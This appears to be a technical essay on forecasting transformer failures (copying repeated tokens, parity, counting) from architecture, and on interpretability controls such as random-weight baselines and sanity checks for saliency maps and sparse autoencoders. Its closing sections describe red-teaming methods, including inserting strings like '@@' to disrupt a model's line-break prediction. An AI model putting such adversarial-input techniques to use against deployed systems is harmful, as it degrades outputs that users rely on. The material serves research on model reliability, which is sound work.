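Transformers often copy using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This works if every token in the text has only one successor. If a token appears several times with different successors, matching that token alone doesn't determine which successor to copy.

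In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether large pretrained models overcome such limits. They based their predictions on C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet a condition. Earlier work proved, for an idealized form of training, that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can solve the task. Experiments suggest that it usually fails to generalize if no such program exists.

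The models had to copy a string forwards or backwards, or name the token to the right or left of a given token. If the given token occurred several times, the task specified its first or last occurrence. In the string "a 4 b 7 a 9", for example, the right-hand neighbour of "a" is 4 for the first occurrence and 9 for the last. When a model reads a token, it can check whether the token has appeared before, but the causal mask stops it from checking whether the token will appear again, which may explain why the first occurrence is easier. The theory predicts no difference between left and right, or between forwards and backwards.

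Veitsman and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on these tasks using strings of up to 50 tokens. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Predicted to generalize | Pretrained models | Fine-tuned GPT-2, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy distinct tokens | Yes | Strong forwards, weaker backwards | Perfect |
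| Copy repeated tokens | No | Near perfect forwards, weaker backwards | Imperfect |
| Neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good on the right, weaker on the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor | Imperfect |

Pretraining removed one predicted weakness, at least for short strings, and the models copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly. They were still not good at finding a first occurrence, although the architecture can learn to do this. Pretraining also introduced a bias towards the forward direction that the theory doesn't predict. Switching off induction heads destroyed forward copying but not backward copying, and switching off their mirror-image counterparts did the reverse. Fine-tuning largely removed the bias, so it comes from the training data rather than the architecture.

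The pretrained models again had trouble with repeated tokens when copying longer texts. They copied passages of about 500 tokens from recent scientific papers without a mistake, but made errors on equally long paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin with many repeated phrases. These errors almost always began after a token that had more than one successor in the paragraph. In one case, the text should have ended with "magnam", but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier. About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph had more than one successor. Such tokens must make up a larger share of the running text, because each occurs at least twice, so the concentration of errors after them is somewhat less striking than the 45% figure suggests.

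These errors probably come from a wrong match rather than collapse, because the paragraphs contain varied words and the information needed to continue correctly is still in the context.

### Copying in 2026

Newer models have the same weakness. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made from two distinct symbols, 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and on turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of inputs, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on copying did not solve the problem.

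The training objective, rather than the architecture, could explain why accuracy falls with length. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimizes the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output is entirely correct. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%, it copies 4,000 tokens without a mistake only 67% of the time.

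It doesn't explain the effect of repetition at a fixed length. Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. Matching predicts this result, because more positions look alike when more of the repetition remains.

Models often seem to have the right information when they make copying errors. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) found that errors cluster where the correct token scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. A method that changes only how the program selects tokens from the model's scores improved accuracy in three models.

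How well a transformer copies text depends on how its architecture encodes position. To copy a token, a model has to look back by a distance that depends on the text's length, and RoPE doesn't easily represent a distance that varies this way. Wen and colleagues arranged the text in a grid, with a new row at every line break, so that the original and the copy line up in columns. One-layer models with this scheme copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. After fine-tuning, language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also copied better with the grid than with RoPE.

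Guo and colleagues represent each token's distance from the start of the original or the copy by its remainders after division by several small primes, which needs little precision. In their trained models, the primes multiply to 5,005, so positions 3 and 5,008 have the same remainders. The models copied almost perfectly up to about 5,005 tokens, and just beyond that their accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply. The design thus determined, before training, where copying would fail. The success below 5,005 also shows that transformers can copy repetitive text if they have a suitable position signal.

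### Why parity is hard to learn

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones, so changing any bit changes the parity. In a string of 1,000 bits, 500, 501 and 502 ones give averages of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and the correct answers are even, odd and even. A network that relies on averages has to switch its answer each time the average changes by 0.001.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a 2020 proof by Hahn that simplified transformers, in which each head attends to a single token, cannot compute parity. Transformers with ordinary attention can compute it in principle, but *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why they rarely learn to. Layer normalization can enlarge a tiny difference by dividing a vector by its own small spread, but this also enlarges the effect of tiny errors in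 the weights. A network that computes parity therefore stops doing so if its weights change slightly. Gradient descent moves in small steps and has little to guide it towards such an isolated solution.

Their theorem uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs of length n. It is n for parity, 1 for naming the first bit, and roughly proportional to √n for deciding whether ones are in the majority. If s is the average sensitivity, a tiny random change to the weights changes the output on long inputs by an average squared amount of at least about

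s/n.

This is 1 for parity, the same as if all the network's answers of 1 and −1 had become 0. It approaches zero for the majority task as the input grows, so the theorem predicts no difficulty there.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with input length, while for three less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings, so neither the data nor gradient descent can fully explain why transformers struggle with it.

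The theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the solutions, not how training reaches them. But the argument extends beyond parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length for multiplication and finding a median.

Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity so far after each bit, every step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. For the input 11000, it writes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, small weight changes had little effect even at a length of about 300.

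### Direct answers

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, January 2026) looked for the smallest problems that GPT-5.2 got wrong when it had to answer immediately. The model gave the wrong parity for 11000 and answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also labeled an 11-character string of parentheses as balanced, although an odd number of parentheses can't balance.

These errors fit the list of sensitive tasks, but they are weak evidence for the theory. There are only 32 five-bit strings, so a network could memorize all the answers. The model may also have received 11000 as one or two tokens instead of five digits. Sato's measure records only the first error, so it doesn't show how common errors are.

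Counting provides a better test of collapse. Many models can now count short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. If collapse explains failures on harder cases, long runs of the same token should cause the most errors, and the count should be missing from the model's final vector.

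Neither prediction fits recent results. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that six models counted less accurately when the target items were mixed with others than when all items were the same. On the mixed sequences, their immediate answers were right 10% to 48% of the time. A simple readout trained on the models' activations came within one of the true count more often than the models answered exactly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) also found that the true count was usually still readable in seven chat models. The models made different kinds of errors, and a change to the later layers that modestly helped Qwen did almost nothing for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. At these lengths, the models seem to fail mostly at turning a count into an answer, though collapse could still matter for much longer inputs.

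### Written reasoning and tools

Written reasoning often helps with counting, but less reliably than the parity result suggests. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on counting between 1 and 20 target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply as the count rose, even in short passages. Reasoning kept accuracy high over a wider range, but accuracy still fell when the count was large and the passage was long.

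This pattern arises because the model does the task in a chain of small steps. Each is easier than the whole task, but the model has to get all of them right. If it has a 2% chance of missing each item, it will count 20 items correctly about 67% of the time. Longer passages make each item harder to find, which lowers overall accuracy.

Reasoning doesn't always improve results and can make them worse. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, reasoning raised the number of items two models could count by 64% and 113%, made no difference for two others, and lowered the number by 40% for another. That last model kept recounting in groups until it ran out of space. Sato found that GPT-5.2 often misjudged a short string of parentheses even in reasoning mode.

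Programs can count, copy and compute parity exactly at any practical length. But as Sato notes, a model may treat a problem as too easy to need a tool and then get it wrong. Barbero and colleagues add that a model often has to copy part of its input into the tool, so a copying error can make the result wrong. A program that reads the input directly from the original file avoids this copying step.

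## Using the forecasts in interpretability and red-teaming

Interpretability researchers study what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers. Knowing the architecture helps them identify which structure the network would have without any training. It also helps red-teamers, who look for inputs that make the network fail, identify candidate failures before they have seen any output.

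### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever a tool finds in it comes from the architecture, the input data, the random weights or the tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper adds an example in which a simple classifier was trained on the activations of BERT, a language model, after all of BERT's weights had been set at random. The classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones to some extent, presumably because random layers pass on information about which words a review contains.

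Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most for an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first.

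| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change |
| GradCAM | Clear change |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Similar appearance, but the signs no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | No change |

The gradient method measures how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation does the same but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. It also highlighted plausible parts of the image when the network had been trained on randomly shuffled labels and could only memorize its training images.

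The maps that failed the test looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no learning. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution, and a one-dimensional example shows how it arises. Suppose a network applies the kernel (−1, 1.5, −1) at every position, then ReLU, and adds up the results. Its input is a long row of pixels with value 1 followed by a long row with value 3. Within each row the weighted sum is negative (−0.5 or −1.5), so ReLU returns zero. The sum is positive only at the first 3, where it is −1 + 4.5 − 3 = 0.5. The gradient is therefore 1.5 at that pixel, −1 at each of its two neighbours and zero everywhere else, so the map shows only the edge.

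Locality and shift equivariance make this a general tendency. Pixels with identical surroundings must have the same gradient, so uniform regions of the image are also uniform in the map, which can change only near an edge. Whether it changes there depends on the weights. If they were all positive, every sum would be positive and this map would be flat.

The result of the control also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the control. In a photograph of a single object, a correct explanation and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels.

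### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and with random weights. A language model describes an SAE feature from example texts, and the feature's score measures how well a language model can use that description to recognize the tokens that activate the feature.

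In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones, though a gap remained in small models such as Pythia-70m. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that much of the features' apparent meaning comes from the text. Even a random transformer starts from the same vector whenever a token recurs, so an SAE can find a feature for that token.

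A random layer can preserve sparse structure. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

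Training did change what the features responded to. In random transformers, most features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained transformers, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learning, not that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

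Other methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a transformer's coordinates, without an SAE. None of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in untrained Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. Because the untrained models also scored above chance (0.50), part of each trained model's score doesn't depend on training, and the difference between trained and untrained scores is more informative than either score alone.

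Researchers can also randomize the SAE instead of the transformer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on two language models while keeping parts of the SAEs random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
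|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When the directions varied realistically in how often they occurred, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They also observed that SAE directions tend to stay near their starting values. This makes it more likely that McCann's unrotated SAEs matched only because they shared a starting point.

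Unlike Heap and colleagues' control, this one uses a fully trained transformer, whose activations contain learned structure, and tests whether the SAE's own learned directions add anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the parts that aren't frozen still learn, so the control doesn't remove everything learned. The survey also cites a test that used a few features to control how a model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. SAEs with frozen directions did markedly worse than trained ones on this test, so a more demanding test can reveal differences that the usual measures miss.

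### Blind spots of sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a neural network, and its architecture limits what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits for several designs. In an SAE with ReLU, a feature is active when w·x + b > 0, where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned. The vectors that meet this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A feature can therefore respond to a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

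Suppose a model represents small, medium and large objects by the values x = −1, 0 and 1 along one direction, and a feature is active when wx + b > 0. The feature is active for medium objects only if b > 0. For small and large objects, wx + b equals b − w and b + w. These average to b, so if b is positive, at least one of them is too. No choice of w and b can therefore produce a feature that is active for medium objects alone. If the three sizes are equally common, the best possible feature for detecting medium objects also responds to one other size, which gives an F1 score of 2/3. The same argument applies whenever one concept's vector is an average of the vectors of other concepts.

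A model with separate features for small and large objects could still represent a medium object by activating neither. But someone reading the features one at a time would find none for medium objects and might conclude that the model ignores them.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the prediction on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. SAEs with ReLU or its variant JumpReLU reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could separate.

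TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each input, can also miss part of a complex concept because they use the same number of features for it as for a simple one. In a second test, with concepts of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. The other designs could adjust the number of active features.

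Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE that compares each activation vector with learned reference points by distance. It scored 1 on both concepts in the plane. But this design assumes that concepts form clusters separated by distance. The test data fit that assumption, so the result doesn't show that the design would work best on real models.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that when transformer components read a feature through a matrix, as they do when passing information to each other, the feature must lie in a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts. This explains why simple tools work and supports looking for directions and subspaces. It doesn't guarantee that a single SAE feature can isolate a concept. For example, small, medium and large objects can share a linear subspace without each size having a single SAE feature that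 isolates it.

### Same function, different geometry

Researchers often compare two networks by testing whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. They compute the similarity between activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two sets of similarities. Rotating the activations leaves the similarities unchanged, so the rotations that prevent an SAE from transferring between training runs don't affect this comparison, although other parameter symmetries do.

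In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of parameter symmetries affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by reversing these operations.

The simplest case is an added neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. Suppose a hidden layer has one neuron, with activations of 1, 1 and 0 for three inputs. If we measure similarity by multiplying activations, the first two inputs have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have 0. Now add the zero-weight neuron, with activations of 0, 10 and 10. The second and third inputs now have a similarity of 100, while the other pairs keep their values. The correlation between the old and new similarities is −0.49, although the network computes the same function.

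Theiss and colleagues prove that someone could rewrite a ReLU network, without changing its function, so that its similarities have a correlation as close to 1 or −1 as desired with those of any reference, including brain recordings. The test inputs must be affinely independent, which rules out three points on a line, for example. Sets of up to 3,073 CIFAR images would normally qualify, because each image has 3,072 numbers. Reaching the full range of correlations can take many extra neurons. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

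The theorem describes which networks are possible, not which ones training usually finds. Idle neurons still have weights, so weight decay penalizes them. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network with the smallest total squared weights for its function has no idle neurons and only one possible pattern of similarities. Each feature then affects that pattern in proportion to its contribution to the output. Low similarity between two networks is therefore better evidence that they compute differently if there is reason to think training kept their weights small.

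High similarity can also mislead. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. In the main tests, on reasoning problems, similarity among 14 trained models was 0.830 on problems that most of them solved and 0.897 on problems that most of them failed. Both values are close to the untrained baseline, so they can't show that the models have learned to reason in the same way.

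### Misleading a character counter

Some forecasts start from a trained network's mechanism instead of its architecture. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must infer their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found three main steps:

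1. Attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this number with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much space is left.
3. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The character count follows a curve that winds through about six dimensions, and ten features cover overlapping stretches of it. The curve avoids the blind spot described above. A suitable bend lets a feature with a flat boundary respond to the middle counts alone, which it could not do if the counts lay on a straight line.

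Gurnee and colleagues also used the architecture to make one correct prediction. A head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single head can't add curvature that its inputs lack. After finding one head that detects the end of a line, they predicted that other heads must help it.

They then used the mechanism to design what they call a visual illusion. In other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attended to the string @@, which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose drew some of these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one.

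As a control, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. The probability of a line break was 0.79 without an insertion. Most sequences changed it moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, and the researchers list seven, including @@, >>, }} and ||, most of which seem related to code. Sequences that distracted the heads more also tended to change the prediction more.

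Softmax explains part of the illusion, because attention to @@ leaves less attention for the line break. But nothing in the architecture treats @@ differently from other tokens. The model learned the role of @@ from code, so predicting this illusion requires knowledge of the trained model or its training data.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The readout in the table is a linear formula that estimates the count from a layer's activations.

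| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly (%) | Best readout (R²) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7 (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

The stronger models also represent the count as an orderly curve, but mostly in three dimensions and usually in later layers than Claude does. Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, since the largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training data is the reason. The two Pythia models have almost the same R² but very different accuracy, so a model can contain the count without using it well.

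These results support the geometry, but T-Tech measured correlations and did not insert distracting characters, so it remains unknown whether @@ causes the illusion in the open models. T-Tech also found that automatic descriptions of position-tracking features often failed to capture what the features do, which is another reason not to rely on description scores.

### Predicting poor transfer from trained representations

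Another approach predicts failure without explaining the mechanism. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) looks for warning signs in the activations of image classifiers. Its main measure is effective dimension, roughly the number of dimensions that the activations for one category occupy. The paper suggests that a low value means the network has compressed its representation too much and kept too few useful features.

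One study trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decay and random seeds. It then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations for CIFAR-100, which has different categories. Across five architectures, accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension on CIFAR-10, and of 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

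Chou and colleagues then applied the method to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. They predicted which set would transfer better to nine other datasets. Their measures were right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy.

The gap overstates the method's advantage. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, so someone who always chose the older ones would have been right about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. The older weights also had the larger effective dimension in nearly all the listed pairs, so much of the method's success could come from favouring the older weights. A better test would use pairs in which the newer weights have the larger effective dimension.

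### A procedure for red-teaming

An architectural forecast can be made before training, but it covers fewer failures than a study of the trained network. A red-teamer can turn it into a test in five steps:

1. List the symmetries and constraints of each component.
2. Work out which inputs they make hard to distinguish, or which positions they favour.
3. Identify what breaks each symmetry, such as padding, a position signal, the optimizer or the data.
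4. Measure the predicted effect in untrained copies of the network.
5. Test the trained network on the predicted inputs and on matched controls, which differ only in the property that should cause the failure.

Step 4 needs several random seeds. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers have extreme, seed-dependent preferences for particular next tokens. An effect that appears with only one seed comes from that seed's particular weights.

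Other controls listed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can narrow down the cause. Resetting one block to random weights tests whether the effect depends on what that block learned, and randomly rotating the activations tests whether it depends on particular axes. Partly trained checkpoints show when the effect appears during training.

### Designing tests for an ordinary language model

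The example model has softmax attention, a causal mask, rotary position encoding and residual connections, and is trained with Adam. The table gives one candidate test for each of four properties.

| Property | Prediction | What could prevent it | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention averages over tokens | Long runs that differ by one token get nearly the same response | Position signals, sharply focused heads | The same tokens in mixed order |
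| Attention weights add up to one | Removing the first token does unusual damage | Gates that switch heads off | Remove another token |
| Causal mask and residual connections | A fact's influence depends on its position | Training on facts at all positions | The same fact and text, with the fact moved |
| Rotation symmetry of the residual stream | Single coordinates have no special meaning | Adam, separate scales for each coordinate | Randomly rotated activations |

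For the first row, a tester could ask the model to copy strings made of equal numbers of two symbols. In the test strings, each symbol forms one long run. The controls have the same symbols in random order, so their length is the same. The tester should check how the tokenizer splits the strings, because it may merge a run into a few long tokens. Spaces between the symbols can prevent this.

The third step limits the forecast, because rotary encoding and focused heads may keep long runs distinguishable. The tester can predict from the architecture that runs will be harder to copy than mixed strings, but not the length at which copying will fail. The tester should therefore try a range of lengths, for example from 16 to 4,096 symbols.

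An untrained model can't copy, so the fourth step has to examine its activations. The tester adds one symbol to a run and measures how far the final vector moves, then does the same with a mixed string. If, across many seeds, the vector moves less for runs than for mixed strings, the architecture is enough to produce the effect. Repeating the measurement with a more precise number format shows how much of the effect is due to rounding.

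The trained model then copies both kinds of string. If it makes more errors on runs and its final vectors for neighbouring lengths are almost equal, the result supports the forecast. If it makes more errors on runs but the vectors remain clearly different, the cause is probably something else, such as how the model matches repeated tokens. Equal accuracy on both kinds would mean the model has overcome the weakness at these lengths.

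A tester needs enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the model copies 90% of the mixed strings correctly and 80% of the runs. With 50 strings of each kind, this difference is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 500 of each, it is 4.5 times the standard error. Testing many properties also creates false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

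The position test in the third row needs two versions of the surrounding text, one with ordinary prose and one with competing facts, to separate the effect of position from the effect of competing facts.

A tester usually can't see a commercial model's activations or train a copy of it, and may not know its architecture. Deezer's researchers face the same problem with music generators whose decoders are secret. The tester can instead measure an untrained version of an open model with a similar design, but the forecast then depends on a guess about how similar the two models are.

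### Compared with undirected testing

There is no evidence that this procedure finds more failures than undirected testing. The closest comparison is Gurnee and colleagues' test of 180 inserted sequences, which doesn't clearly favour the directed approach. Seven of the sequences had a large effect, so trying them in random order would have found one after about 23 attempts on average. Understanding the heads led directly to @@ and explained why it works, but took far more effort than 23 attempts. The experiment also started from a mechanism in a trained model, so it provides little evidence about forecasts from architecture.

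A fair comparison would give two groups of testers the same model, the same number of queries and the same working time, including time spent on derivations. One group would follow the procedure, and the other would search freely or with an automated tool. The groups would be compared by how many of the distinct failures they found could be reproduced by a third group on new inputs. Repeating the study on models with different architectures would show whether the forecasts help, since a list derived for the wrong architecture should give testers no advantage.
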